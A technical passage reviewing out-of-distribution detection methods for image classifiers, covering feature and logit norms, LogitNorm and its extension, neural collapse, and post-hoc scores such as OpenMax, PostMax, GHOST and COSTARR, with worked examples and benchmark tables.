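Here ‖l‖ is the Euclidean length of the logit vector, and τ is the temperature, a constant. The divided logits always have length 1/τ, so multiplying all the original logits by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged. For logits of (6, 0, 0, 0) and class 1, doubling every logit lowers the cross-entropy from 0.007 to 0.00002. With τ = 0.5, the LogitNorm loss is 0.34 before and after doubling. Training can therefore lower the LogitNorm loss only by changing the proportions between the logits.

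The temperature limits how low the loss can go. The paper proves a lower bound of log(1 + (K−1)·exp(−2/τ)), which is 0.80 for ten classes at τ = 1. The real limit is higher, because reaching the bound would require a correct logit of 1 and nine others of −1, which is impossible for a vector of length one. The correct logit can exceed all the others by at most √(K/(K−1)), or 1.05, which gives a loss of 1.42 and a probability of only 0.24. A small τ brings the limit close to zero, and the paper uses 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Images of random noise replace unknown inputs when tuning τ, so even tuning needs no real outliers.

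LogitNorm lowered the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. These are averages over five runs and six test sets, with the largest softmax score as the detector. Accuracy on the known classes changed by about 0.1 percentage points. However, the six test sets, which contain textures, house numbers and scenes, are all far OOD data.

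### Why removing the norm can widen the gap

LogitNorm removes the norm from the loss, while the Objectosphere loss adds a term to separate the norms of known and unknown inputs. Both improve detection, and measuring the norms after training resolves the apparent contradiction. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks. The norms for unknown inputs are measured on SVHN, and the false positive rate is averaged over all six test sets.

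| Loss | Logit norm, known | Logit norm, unknown | Ratio | FPR at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy plus a penalty on the logit norm | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 15.7% |

LogitNorm removes the logit norm from the loss, but the trained network has a larger relative gap between the logit norms of known and unknown inputs. At test time, the softmax uses the unnormalised logits, so the score still reflects their norm. In the control (middle row), penalising the logit norm of all training samples reduced the norm for known and unknown inputs alike, and detection got worse. Reducing the norm therefore helps only if unknown inputs end up with smaller logit norms than known ones.

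The absolute gap in length shrank from 1.89 to 0.99, but it became more useful because of how softmax responds to length. With ten classes and a logit vector of length n, the largest possible softmax score is 1 / (1 + 9·exp(−1.054n)). This limit is above 0.999 at lengths of both 10.91 and 12.80, so softmax scores barely separate the two. It is 0.16 at a length of 0.49 and 0.35 at a length of 1.48. LogitNorm keeps the logits in the range where a difference in length still changes the probabilities.

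By the same calculation, a known image with a logit norm of 1.48 cannot get a probability above 0.35, however clear the image is. A rejection threshold carried over from an ordinary network would therefore reject nearly everything. Average confidence on CIFAR-10 differed from accuracy by 67 percentage points until the experimenters rescaled the logits with a single constant, which cut the gap to 0.4 points.

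It is less clear why the logits of unknown inputs stay short, since no term in the loss applies to them. One plausible reason is that unfamiliar images activate fewer features from the start, and cross-entropy then makes the difference harder to see by lengthening the logits of all inputs. The paper does not test this.

*T2FNorm* (2023) applies the same idea to the feature vector, dividing it by its length during training but not at scoring time. Dividing at scoring time as well made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 worse at detecting unknown images, because it removed the difference in magnitude. The detector therefore needs the norm whether the network was trained with a norm penalty or with normalisation. A norm penalty uses negative examples to create the difference, while normalisation stops cross-entropy from lengthening the vectors of images the network already classifies well.

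This does not conflict with Park, Jung and colleagues' finding that dividing by length improved scores on CIFAR-10, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way. How length should be handled at test time depends on how the training loss affected it.

### Two kinds of collapse

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, argue that LogitNorm causes two problems in feature space. In dimensional collapse, the features of known images vary almost entirely along a few directions, so the network discards information that other detectors could use. In origin collapse, the features of unknown images gather around zero instead of spreading over the other regions where known images are rare, such as the boundaries between classes. They saw origin collapse in a network with two features, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on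 SVHN.

The Objectosphere loss trains the network to map unknown inputs to the origin of feature space. This suits a detector that scores inputs by feature norm, but a detector that relies on feature direction has less information to use if every unknown input ends up at the same point.

Ding and colleagues find origin collapse even after ordinary cross-entropy training, and argue that LogitNorm encourages it further. The logit norm is roughly proportional to the feature norm, so LogitNorm in effect measures each sample by its distance from the origin. They formalise this relationship as a lower bound on the logit norm, equal to a multiple of the feature norm minus a small term for the biases. With more features than classes, this bound cannot hold everywhere, because a feature vector of any length that is orthogonal to all the class weights has logits equal to the biases. Their plots still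 support the intuition by showing that the two norms rise together on real images.

Their remedy, Extended LogitNorm, divides by the average distance to the decision boundaries. If m is the class with the largest logit, the boundary between m and another class i is the set of points where the two logits are equal. The distance from a feature vector to that boundary is the difference between the logits divided by the length of the difference between the weight vectors. Averaging over the other K − 1 classes gives

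D(x) = [1/(K−1)] · sum over i ≠ m of (l_m − l_i) / ‖W_m − W_i‖

The new loss is ordinary cross-entropy on l/D(x). In the earlier example with four classes, whose weights are unit vectors along the axes, a feature vector of (3, 0, 0, 0) lies 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 from each of the three boundaries, so the divided logits are (1.41, 0, 0, 0). At (6, 0, 0, 0) the logits and the distances both double and the divided logits stay the same, so lengthening the feature vector does not lower this loss either.

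Extended LogitNorm works without a temperature to tune, probably because the network can set the scale of l/D(x) through the size of its weights. Doubling every class weight vector doubles the logits but leaves the distances unchanged. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, so it probably takes over part of the role of the temperature τ.

Ding and colleagues also argue geometrically that features no longer have to collapse to one point with the new loss. LogitNorm's divisor has its minimum only at the origin, while D(x) is zero wherever all the logits are equal, which in a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes is a space of 503 dimensions. The conclusion may be right, but the argument is loose. Without biases, neither loss changes when a feature vector grows or shrinks, so neither pulls features directly towards the minimum of its divisor. The paper's better evidence is its measurement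 that the features of known images vary more evenly across directions under the new loss.

The table gives their AUROC with the largest softmax score. The networks are ResNet-18s, except for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

| Known classes | Unknown data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Extended LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.907 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
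| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.845 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.769 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.852 | 0.915 | 0.932 |

Both losses helped on far data in every case. On near data, Extended LogitNorm clearly helped only on CIFAR-10. Its gain on ImageNet was small, since the score rose from 0.800 to 0.832 on NINCO but fell from 0.721 to 0.705 on SSB-Hard. On a dataset with many classes, it is therefore unlikely to help much in detecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

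The clearer advantage over LogitNorm is that other detectors still work. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on near data rose from 0.906 to 0.926 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.816 to 0.827 on ImageNet-200, and stayed at about 0.80 on CIFAR-100. LogitNorm can fail badly with scores other than softmax. On ImageNet-200, Abrahao measured an AUROC of 0.297 for LogitNorm with the energy score and 0.265 with ReAct, both worse than guessing.

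The energy score may fail partly because of its settings. For short logit vectors, the sum of exponentials is roughly K plus the sum of the logits plus half their squared length. With 200 classes and a length of 1.5, the squared-length term adds only about 1.1 to a total near 200. The score then mostly follows the sum of the logits, which carries little information about the top class. The LogitNorm experiments avoided this by dividing the logits by 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.01 on CIFAR-100 before computing the energy. A benchmark that divides every network's logits by the usual constant of 1 would put LogitNorm at a disadvantage.

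Ding and colleagues also report better calibration, with predicted probabilities closer to actual accuracy, when the final system divides the logits by D(x). The calibration error is then 1.8%, compared with 3.3% for ordinary training, but it is 26.7% with raw logits. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.5% after 100 epochs, compared with 95.1% for cross-entropy, and the two were equal after 200.

A more drastic option is to place all features on a sphere. Every vector then has the same length, so a norm score is useless and detection depends on distances along the sphere. CIDER, for example, draws samples towards a direction for their class and pushes the directions of different classes apart. In tests by Ding and colleagues, CIDER matched plain training on near data for CIFAR-10, at 0.907 with the nearest-neighbour score, but on CIFAR-100 it reached only 0.731, compared with 0.802 for plain training.

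### Neural collapse

The remaining methods build on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues well after the network fits its training data, the feature vectors of each class contract towards their class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K−1), which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten. Each class weight vector also lines up with its class mean.

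Known features then occupy a space with about as many dimensions as there are classes, while the full feature space of a ResNet-18 has 512. The remaining directions are at right angles to every class weight and form the null space of the classifier, so moving a feature along them changes no logit. Real networks only approach this state. In a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Abrahao found that the space spanned by the class weights held 72% of the squared length of features from known images and 65% for unknown images.

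### A target length that depends on direction

Abrahao's method, GEODE, needs no real outliers because it makes artificial ones by shuffling feature values between known samples. Shrinking all of these to zero length helps the softmax score, but it also moves outliers that point towards a known class away from their original surroundings, where a nearest-neighbour detector needs accurate distances. Abrahao therefore wanted a target length that is zero for a vector unrelated to any class and rises to a fixed share of the normal length for one that points straight at a class mean.

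Let s be the cosine between the outlier and the nearest class mean, and r a running average of the feature norm of known samples. The target is

t = s² · α · r

where α is the share of the known norm that an outlier keeps at s = 1. With r = 10 and α = 0.2, the target is 2 at s = 1, 0.5 at s = 0.5 and 0 at s = 0. The square is not essential, as a target proportional to s gave almost the same results. The full loss has three parts:

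cross-entropy on known samples + average of (‖F‖ − t)² over outliers + w · average of max(0, r − ‖F‖)² over known samples

The last term is the Objectosphere penalty on short known samples with r in place of ξ. This removes the need to choose ξ, but the target changes during training because some known samples fall below the average unless all have the same norm, and increasing their norms raises the average. Abrahao sets w to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and to zero on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, because the term severely damaged detection on CIFAR-100. Someone with a new dataset and no outliers could choose w by holding out a few known classes. The method adds less than 2% to training time.

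The outlier term also changes the direction of vectors, because the target depends on direction. Turning an outlier towards the nearest class mean raises its target closer to the outlier's current length, which lowers the loss. For an outlier of length 8 with s = 0.5, and r and α as above, the inward pull is 15 and the sideways pull is about 3.2. The sideways pull disappears for vectors that already point at a class mean.

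It is also unclear how much varying the target matters. In Abrahao's measurements, the average shuffled vector has a cosine of 0.096 to the nearest class mean. If the training code measures the cosine in the same way, that vector's target at r = 10 is about 0.02, which is practically zero. Only the unusual shuffled vectors that resemble a class get a noticeably different target.

### What the theorems establish

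Abrahao supports the design with four theorems that use neural collapse. The first shows that, under exact collapse with equal class sizes, the average of the shuffled vectors is the common centre of all classes. This centre lies at right angles to every class mean measured from it. A shuffled vector therefore favours no class on average, which justifies a target near zero.

The second theorem compares the penalties for positive and zero targets. If the target t is positive and no larger than the outlier's feature norm ‖F‖, then its penalty, (‖F‖ − t)², is smaller than ‖F‖², the penalty for a zero target. This is true of any such target, including one that does not depend on direction.

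The third matters for distance-based detectors. Shortening a vector from length r₀ to t without changing its direction moves its tip by r₀ − t, so by the triangle inequality its distance to any other point changes by at most r₀ − t. With a zero target, this limit is r₀. For an outlier of length 10, the varying target lowers the limit from 10 to 8 if the outlier points at a class mean, but only to 9.5 if s = 0.5.

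These limits only cap the change in distance, and the actual change can be smaller. Suppose a known sample lies at (10, 0) and an outlier of length 10 lies 60 degrees away from it, at (5, 8.66). The two are 10 apart. Moving the outlier to zero leaves the distance at 10, while moving it to its target length of 0.5 reduces the distance to 9.76, so the varying target distorts the distance more in this case. The theorem also applies only to artificial outliers that keep their direction, but the loss changes their direction. The theorem makes the design reasonable, but only experiments can show whether nearest-neighbour detection still works.

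According to another proposition in the paper, no score based on the norm alone can detect far OOD data under exact collapse when there are many more features than classes. The proof assumes that such data have the same norm as known images. In Abrahao's measurements, however, far images had the shortest features, measured from the average feature vector of known images. The proposition describes an idealised limit that this network had not reached.

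### Sending outliers into the null space

The fourth theorem is a criticism of a rival method. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train with real outliers and push their features into the null space instead of towards zero. The method, PFS, adds a separation loss to outlier exposure (OE):

separation loss = (1/K) · [|cos(F, W_1)| + … + |cos(F, W_K)|]

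The first new term in PFS is zero when an outlier's feature vector is at right angles to every class weight vector. If the classifier has no biases, the softmax output for such a vector is uniform, whatever the vector's length. The Objectosphere penalty discourages long vectors in these directions, whereas PFS allows them by design. The second new term pulls the feature vector of each known sample towards the weight vector of its class.

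On far data, PFS lowered the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate from 37.8% with OE to 29.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 3.4% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10. In a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown data, the rate was 24.6% for PFS and 25.1% for OE. The method needs a large enough feature space, and its advantage on CIFAR-100 shrank to about two percentage points in a network with 64 features and 100 classes.

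Abrahao's theorem considers an outlier entirely in the null space and a known feature entirely outside it. The two vectors are at right angles, so if both have length r, the distance between them is about 1.41r by Pythagoras. This is the same for every class and every outlier, so the distances no longer show which class an outlier resembles. In Abrahao's reimplementation of PFS, only 7% of the squared length of unknown features lay outside the null space, and the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.1438 on CIFAR-10.

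The theorem alone does not explain the AUROC of 0.14. A nearest-neighbour detector relies on unknown images lying farther from the training images than known test images do. An AUROC of 0.14 means that they usually lay closer, and reversing the score would give 0.86. If known features cluster tightly, known test images have distances near zero and unknown ones near 1.41r, which would make detection almost perfect. Abrahao acknowledges that the outcome also depends on how tight the classes are.

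Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that PFS training should improve a nearest-neighbour score. After PFS training, known images lay 1.47 from their class mean on average and unknown images 6.18, compared with 2.31 and 3.08 after ordinary training. However, they evaluate PFS only with the softmax score and with a score of their own that adds the average cosine to the class weights, so they don't test this directly.

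The two studies used different networks and outliers, and probably different unknown images. In Abrahao's version, known features may also have spread into the null space, since the share of their squared length outside that space fell from 72% to 61%. The collapse also occurred on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.198, so it was not specific to one dataset. But it comes from a single reimplementation, and anyone who wants to combine PFS with a distance-based detector should test the combination first.

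### Near OOD scores on CIFAR-10

Abrahao ran all the methods below on a ResNet-18, using the code of the public benchmark OpenOOD. The table gives the AUROC on near-OOD data. Rotation prediction trains the network on a second task, recognising the angle by which an image has been rotated.

| Training | Real outliers | Largest softmax score | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | no | 0.8803 | 0.8758 | 0.9064 |
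| LogitNorm | no | 0.8974 | 0.9104 | 0.8968 |
| Rotation prediction | no | 0.9254 | 0.9167 | 0.8967 |
| GEODE | no | 0.9030 | 0.9230 | 0.8904 |
| OE | yes | 0.9491 | 0.9344 | 0.8893 |
| PFS | yes | 0.9375 | 0.9374 | 0.1438 |
| OE with GEODE | yes | 0.9502 | 0.9528 | 0.9479 |

Compared with plain training, GEODE gained 0.047 with the energy score and lost 0.016 with nearest neighbours, though its nearest-neighbour figure comes from a single run. Among the methods that use no real outliers, GEODE performed best with the energy score, but rotation prediction did better with softmax and slightly better with nearest neighbours.

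GEODE lowers the nearest-neighbour AUROC because it penalises known samples with short feature vectors. Without that penalty, the nearest-neighbour AUROC was 0.911, slightly above plain training, but the gain fell from 0.023 to 0.014 with the softmax score and from 0.047 to 0.023 with the energy score. In a larger network, a WRN-28-10, the full method raised the energy AUROC from 0.889 to 0.934 and lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC by only 0.002.

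Abrahao's comparison doesn't include Extended LogitNorm, but Ding and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark with the same type of network. It scored 0.929 with softmax and 0.926 with nearest neighbours, both better than GEODE. The two papers' figures for plain training match exactly, which makes this comparison more trustworthy than most between separate papers. But Ding and colleagues report 0.923 for ordinary LogitNorm with softmax, where Abrahao found 0.897, and that difference is about as large as Extended LogitNorm's lead over GEODE with softmax. On present evidence, Extended LogitNorm is still the more sensible first choice for a builder who has no negatives and wants to keep a nearest-neighbour detector.

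GEODE's advantage fades as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100, after 400 epochs, it led plain training by 0.002 or less with all three scores, which is mostly within the variation between runs. Abrahao says it beats plain training at every matched number of epochs, but in the paper's tables its softmax AUROC after 200 epochs is 0.804, compared with 0.812 for plain training. On ImageNet-200 with near data, it scored 0.011 below plain training with softmax and 0.002 above it with nearest neighbours. On far data it was worse with all three scores. Abrahao attributes this to weaker neural collapse with 200 classes, where the class means that the target relies on are less distinct.

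## Scoring at test time: OpenMax and other methods applied after training

A training loss determines the feature vectors a network produces, but a detector also needs a rule that turns each vector into a score. Detection can succeed or fail depending on the rule, as LogitNorm's failure with the energy score showed. When a network has learned to give unknown inputs short feature vectors, how the score changes with vector length matters most. Some scores rise with length, some do not depend on it, and one falls when a vector is too short or too long for its class.

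### Scores computed from the logits

The three simplest post-hoc scores need only the logits:

MSS(x) = the largest of S_1(x), …, S_K(x)

MLS(x) = the largest of l_1(x), …, l_K(x)

energy(x) = log[exp(l_1(x)) + … + exp(l_K(x))]

Without biases in the final layer, the maximum softmax score (MSS) rises with the feature norm but levels off near 1. Vaze and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using it. With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so a classifier that generalises better should also have more reliable confidence. Accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95 across the small benchmark datasets they tested. But the theory applies only to inputs from the known classes, so it doesn't guarantee reliable confidence on unknown inputs such as a Devanagari character.

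The maximum logit score (MLS) is more sensitive to the feature norm than MSS is, because without biases every logit is proportional to that norm. This helps only if the norm separates known from unknown inputs. Bisgin and colleagues compared the two scores on networks trained with EOS, at an FPR of 0.01. MLS had the higher CCR when the known classes were dogs and the unknown ones were things like vehicles and food, but MSS did better when the unknown classes resembled the known ones.

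The energy score lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K. (Many papers reverse its sign, so that low values mean known.) For long feature vectors, it grows almost exactly as fast as the top logit. For short ones, it mostly follows the average logit, as with LogitNorm, and can fall as the vector lengthens if that average is negative. When there are many classes, the energy score can also rank an input with a flat softmax above one with a clear top logit. With 1,000 classes, an input with a top logit of 5 and all others at 0 has an energy of 7.05, while an input with every logit at 0.15 has an energy of 7.06. MLS gives these inputs 5 and 0.15.

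### OpenMax step by step

OpenMax asks whether an input's pattern of activations is typical of the class that the network has chosen. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed it for networks that are already trained. It calls the list of values it examines the activation vector. The calibration needs only the training images:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
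2. For each class, average their activation vectors to get a mean activation vector.
3. Measure the distance from each kept image to its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The tail size is the number of distances used in the fit.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. With a shift t, a scale s and a shape k, it turns a distance d into a probability that the input is an outlier for the class:

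w(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − t)/s)^k) if d is above t, and 0 otherwise

At test time, OpenMax revises the α highest logits:

1. For the class at rank i, compute the distance from the input to that class's mean and the outlier probability w.
2. Keep a share 1 − [(α − i)/α] · w of the logit.
3. Add up everything removed from the logits and use the sum as the logit of a new "unknown" class.
4. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

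If a classifier with three classes produces logits of (5, 2, 1), ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.94. If that class has a Weibull model with t = 4, s = 2 and k = 2, and the input lies 6.45 from the class mean, then w is 0.78. With α = 10, the factor (α − i)/α is 0.9 for the top rank, so the top logit is multiplied by 1 − 0.9 · 0.78 = 0.3. If the other two logits are multiplied by 0.9 and 1.0, the calculation is as follows.

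| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 5 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | none |
| Retained share | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | none |
| Revised logit | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The logits sum to 8 before and after, because OpenMax only moves activation from the known classes to the unknown one. The order of the known classes can change, and class 2 now has a higher logit than class 1.

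A typical image of class 1, by contrast, is close to the mean of class 1 and far from the other two means. OpenMax therefore keeps the full logit for class 1, but only 0.2 of the logit for class 2 and 0.3 of the logit for class 3. The revised logits are 5, 0.4 and 0.3, with 2.3 for "unknown", and class 1 still has a probability of 0.92.

That outcome depends on the runners-up having low logits. Suppose the top class has a logit of 15 and keeps all of it, while the next nine classes have logits of 8 and the input is extremely far from each of them. The removed parts add up to 28.8, which exceeds 15, so OpenMax rejects the input even though it fits its class perfectly. A large α is therefore risky in networks where many classes have high logits at once. Negative logits cause a different problem, because keeping only part of a negative number raises it.

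Bendale and Boult chose α = 10 and a tail size of 20 for an ImageNet network. Larger tails rejected more unknown images, but also more known ones. The paper's formula for the retained share has exp(−…), but according to the text, it should have the Weibull probability, 1 − exp(−…). Using the formula as printed would keep 80% of the top logit in the example instead of 30%, and the share would rise as the input moved further from the class mean.

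### Where the feature norm enters OpenMax

The original activation vector consists of the logits, the class scores that the network passes to the softmax. Bendale and Boult chose it because the scores of related classes rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks and of whales. An image constructed to be misclassified as a hammerhead may raise that score but leave the related ones low, which puts its activation vector far from the class mean.

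Since logits scale with the feature norm, a vector that is much too long or much too short also lies far from the mean. But OpenMax handles short vectors less well, because it builds the unknown logit from what it removes from the original logits, and when those are small the unknown logit cannot be large. With logits of (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and extreme distances to all three means, the probability of "unknown" is only 0.39. With hundreds of classes, every probability would be close to zero. Bendale and Boult noticed that some unknown images have low activation overall without an unusual pattern, so they kept the threshold on the highest probability. Most unknown inputs to a norm-penalised network should look like this, so the threshold will be responsible for rejecting many of them.

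A widely used implementation, in the VAST software package, measures something else. Bisgin and colleagues, who used it, take the activation vector to be F(x), the input to the final linear layer. Both papers use the word "penultimate", but Bendale and Boult mean the layer before the softmax. The VAST version also replaces the distance with

d = κ · [1 − cos(F(x), mean of class c)]

where κ is an adjustable multiplier. The cosine ignores length, so a feature vector of length 1 has the same distance as one of length 100 in the same direction. Bendale and Boult had warned against using the cosine alone because it leaves such distant points inside the class, and they combined it with the Euclidean distance.

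In the VAST version, feature length still affects the result through the logits. If a very short feature vector points straight at a class mean, OpenMax removes nothing from that class's logit, but the logits are all near zero, so the softmax is nearly flat.

The settings do not carry over between versions. Bisgin and colleagues searched for the best values on known and negative validation images and found tail sizes between 250 and 1,000, α between 2 and 10, and κ between 1.5 and 2.3, with no clear pattern across datasets or training losses. They suspect that κ has to be above one because the network places training images closer to the class means than it does new images. Fitting the Weibull models on held-out known images might remove the need for κ.

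### The Extreme Value Machine and PROSER

The Extreme Value Machine (EVM), which Rudd and colleagues published in 2017, models the gaps between classes instead of the spread within them. For each training sample, it fits a Weibull distribution to the distances to the nearest samples of other classes. The fit gives the probability that a new input at a given distance belongs with that sample, and a class's score is the highest such probability among its samples. Because the method compares each sample with all samples of other classes, the computation needed for fitting grows with the square of the training set size. Bisgin and colleagues use cosine distances here too, so the score does not depend on the feature norm.

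Training with EOS improved OpenMax but not EVM, whose CCR in the dog experiment fell from 0.31 to 0.03 at an FPR of 0.01. The use of cosine distance may explain this difference. EOS mainly shortens the features of unknown inputs, and cosine distance does not depend on length. The same is true of the distances in OpenMax, but OpenMax, unlike EVM, then passes the logits through a softmax, and the logits do depend on length. Bisgin and colleagues instead suggest that the spacing between known classes is a poor guide to where unknown inputs lie.

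PROSER, which Zhou, Ye and Zhan published in 2021, is only partly a post-hoc method, because it fine-tunes the trained network. It mixes the intermediate features of two images from different classes and treats the mixtures as negatives. It also adds several extra outputs and uses the largest as the logit for "unknown". For known images, the loss pushes one of these outputs into second place behind the correct class, which places the boundary of "unknown" close to every class. Bisgin and colleagues rewrote the code for their tests and corrected an error in the original, which did not check that the two mixed images had different labels.

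PROSER's score is the largest softmax probability among the known classes, and it does not always rise with the feature norm. The extra logits also scale with the norm, so a longer feature vector raises the probability of whichever output has the largest logit. For example, if the best known class has a logit of 0.4 per unit of length and the only other output, the extra one, has 0.5, the known class's probability falls from 0.50 at length zero to 0.27 at length 10. The same can happen with a background class. With either method, a long feature vector can therefore be evidence for rejection, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the Objectosphere loss.

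### PostMax: dividing by the norm

Three recent methods from the groups around Terrance Boult and Manuel Günther, two of the researchers who proposed the Objectosphere loss, treat feature length in different ways. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduce the first, PostMax, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*. It starts from their finding that modern networks trained on ImageNet generally give unknown images longer feature vectors than known ones, which contradicts the premise of the Objectosphere loss.

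In a large vision transformer, ViT-H, 20 known images of one class had an average norm of 3.48. Images from five other datasets that the network mistook for that class had average norms between 5.26 and 5.92. The unknown images strongly activated features that known images of the class left almost inactive. PostMax therefore divides the largest logit by the feature norm:

score(x) = Ψ(l_m(x) / ‖F(x)‖)

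Here m is the predicted class and Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of a generalised Pareto distribution, which is recommended in extreme value theory for values above a threshold. PostMax fits this distribution to the divided logits of all correctly classified training images, so there is no tail size to choose. Ψ makes the output easier to read as a probability but never reverses the order of two scores, so the change in ranking comes from the division.

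In a layer without biases, the ratio equals ‖W_m‖ cos α_m. The feature norm cancels, leaving the angle to the class weight vector and a constant for the class. PostMax thus removes a misleading signal from MLS when unknown inputs have long features, but a useful one when they have short features. Cruz and colleagues suggest multiplying by the norm instead if a preliminary test shows that unknown inputs have smaller norms.

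Cruz and colleagues suggest that large networks differ from small ones because stray features rarely combine into a strong response when there are few classes, whereas with 1,000 classes many small activations can add up to one. Architecture may also explain the difference. The transformers and ConvNeXt networks in their tests belong to families that normally apply a LayerNorm just before the final linear layer, which removes most of the original differences in feature length. Dhamija and colleagues and Vaze and colleagues found short features for unknown inputs in small convolutional networks. The comparison cannot identify the cause because the number of classes, network size and architecture all changed together.

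### GHOST: too long or too short

The second method makes no assumption about the direction of the difference. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, record the mean μ_d and the standard deviation σ_d of each feature for each class, using the correctly classified training images. For a test input they add up how many standard deviations each feature lies from the mean of the predicted class, and divide the top logit by the sum:

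s(x) = |F_1 − μ_1|/σ_1 + … + |F_D − μ_D|/σ_D

score(x) = l_m(x) / s(x)

Here D is the number of features. Vectors that are too long or too short both have a large s, but for the same s the longer vector scores higher, because the logit in the numerator grows with length. If a vector of length r points exactly along a class mean of length r₀, its score is proportional to r / |r − r₀|. This ratio is 1 at half the normal length and 0.33 at a quarter, and it approaches 0 as the vector shrinks further. At double the normal length it is 2, and it falls towards 1, but never below, as the vector grows.

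GHOST (Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique) assumes that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this on the 1,280,000 combinations of feature and class in a large transformer, and the test rejected normality for 2.79% of them. They consider this consistent with the expected error rate, but they used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false rejection, so most of the roughly 36,000 rejections are probably genuine. The assumption still seems to be a fair approximation for most features. On DenseNet-121, where the test rejected 8.27%, GHOST performed worse than on the other networks, though DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate network.

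Keeping separate statistics for each class helps when known classes differ in their typical norm. At an FPR of 0.1 with NINCO as the unknown data, the standard deviation of CCR across classes was 21% of its mean with GHOST and 45% with MSS. With GHOST, a strict threshold therefore does less harm to the classes that the network already finds difficult. Some disparity remains because GHOST compares the features with their own class but leaves the logit on a common scale. A class with short features tends to have lower logits, and so lower scores.

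### COSTARR: features that the class ignores

The third method uses information that the final layer discards. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that each class has many weights close to zero, so an unknown object may strongly activate features that the predicted class barely uses and hardly change the logit. COSTARR therefore looks for unfamiliar features as well as the missing familiar ones that Dietterich and Guyer used to explain low scores.

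It compares two lists of numbers with their averages for the predicted class m. One is the feature vector F(x). The other holds the products of each feature with its weight, F_1·W_m1, F_2·W_m2 and so on, whose sum is the logit (apart from any bias). COSTARR joins the lists into one vector C(x), takes the cosine between C(x) and its class average, and multiplies by the top logit:

score(x) = (scaled top logit) · ½ · [1 + cos(C(x), average C of class m)]

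The scaling maps the range of logits on correctly classified training images to the interval from 0 to 1 and clips values outside that range. For one class in an ImageNet transformer, the top logit averaged 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the most confident unknown images. Their COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369, respectively.

The feature norm cancels in the cosine because lengthening F(x) scales both lists by the same factor. The norm affects the score only through the scaled logit, so the score rises with the norm until the logit reaches the top of the training range.

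Rabinowitz and colleagues dispute the premise of PostMax, although the two papers share several authors. They see no consistent tendency for unknown inputs to have longer or shorter features than known ones. They note that some known classes in a single network have smaller norms than the unknown inputs, and others have larger norms. Their results fit that view. With NINCO as the unknown data, PostMax had a larger area under the OSCR curve than MSS on the Hiera-H transformer (0.784 against 0.760), but a smaller one on a ResNet-50 (0.624 against 0.664).

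The evidence that both lists matter is weaker. Without the logit, the area on Hiera-H with NINCO was 0.809 with the features alone, 0.807 with the products alone and 0.809 with both. On the ResNet-50, the products alone reached only 0.365. But these reduced versions also choose the class by similarity instead of by logit, so part of that drop may come from misclassified known images.

### Choosing a score for a norm-penalised network

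A small example compares the scores on three inputs to a classifier with two classes and no biases. The first class has a mean feature vector of (8, 6), standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the weight vector (0.8, 0.6). The second class has the weight vector (−0.6, 0.8). For COSTARR, the logits on training images range from 4 to 12. One input is typical of the first class, one has a feature vector equal to half that class's mean, and one has a feature vector equal to twice the mean.

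| Score | Typical (9, 5.5) | Half length (4, 3) | Double length (16, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSS | 0.99999 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| MLS | 10.5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Energy | 10.5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| PostMax, before Ψ | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GHOST | 10.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| COSTARR | 0.81 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

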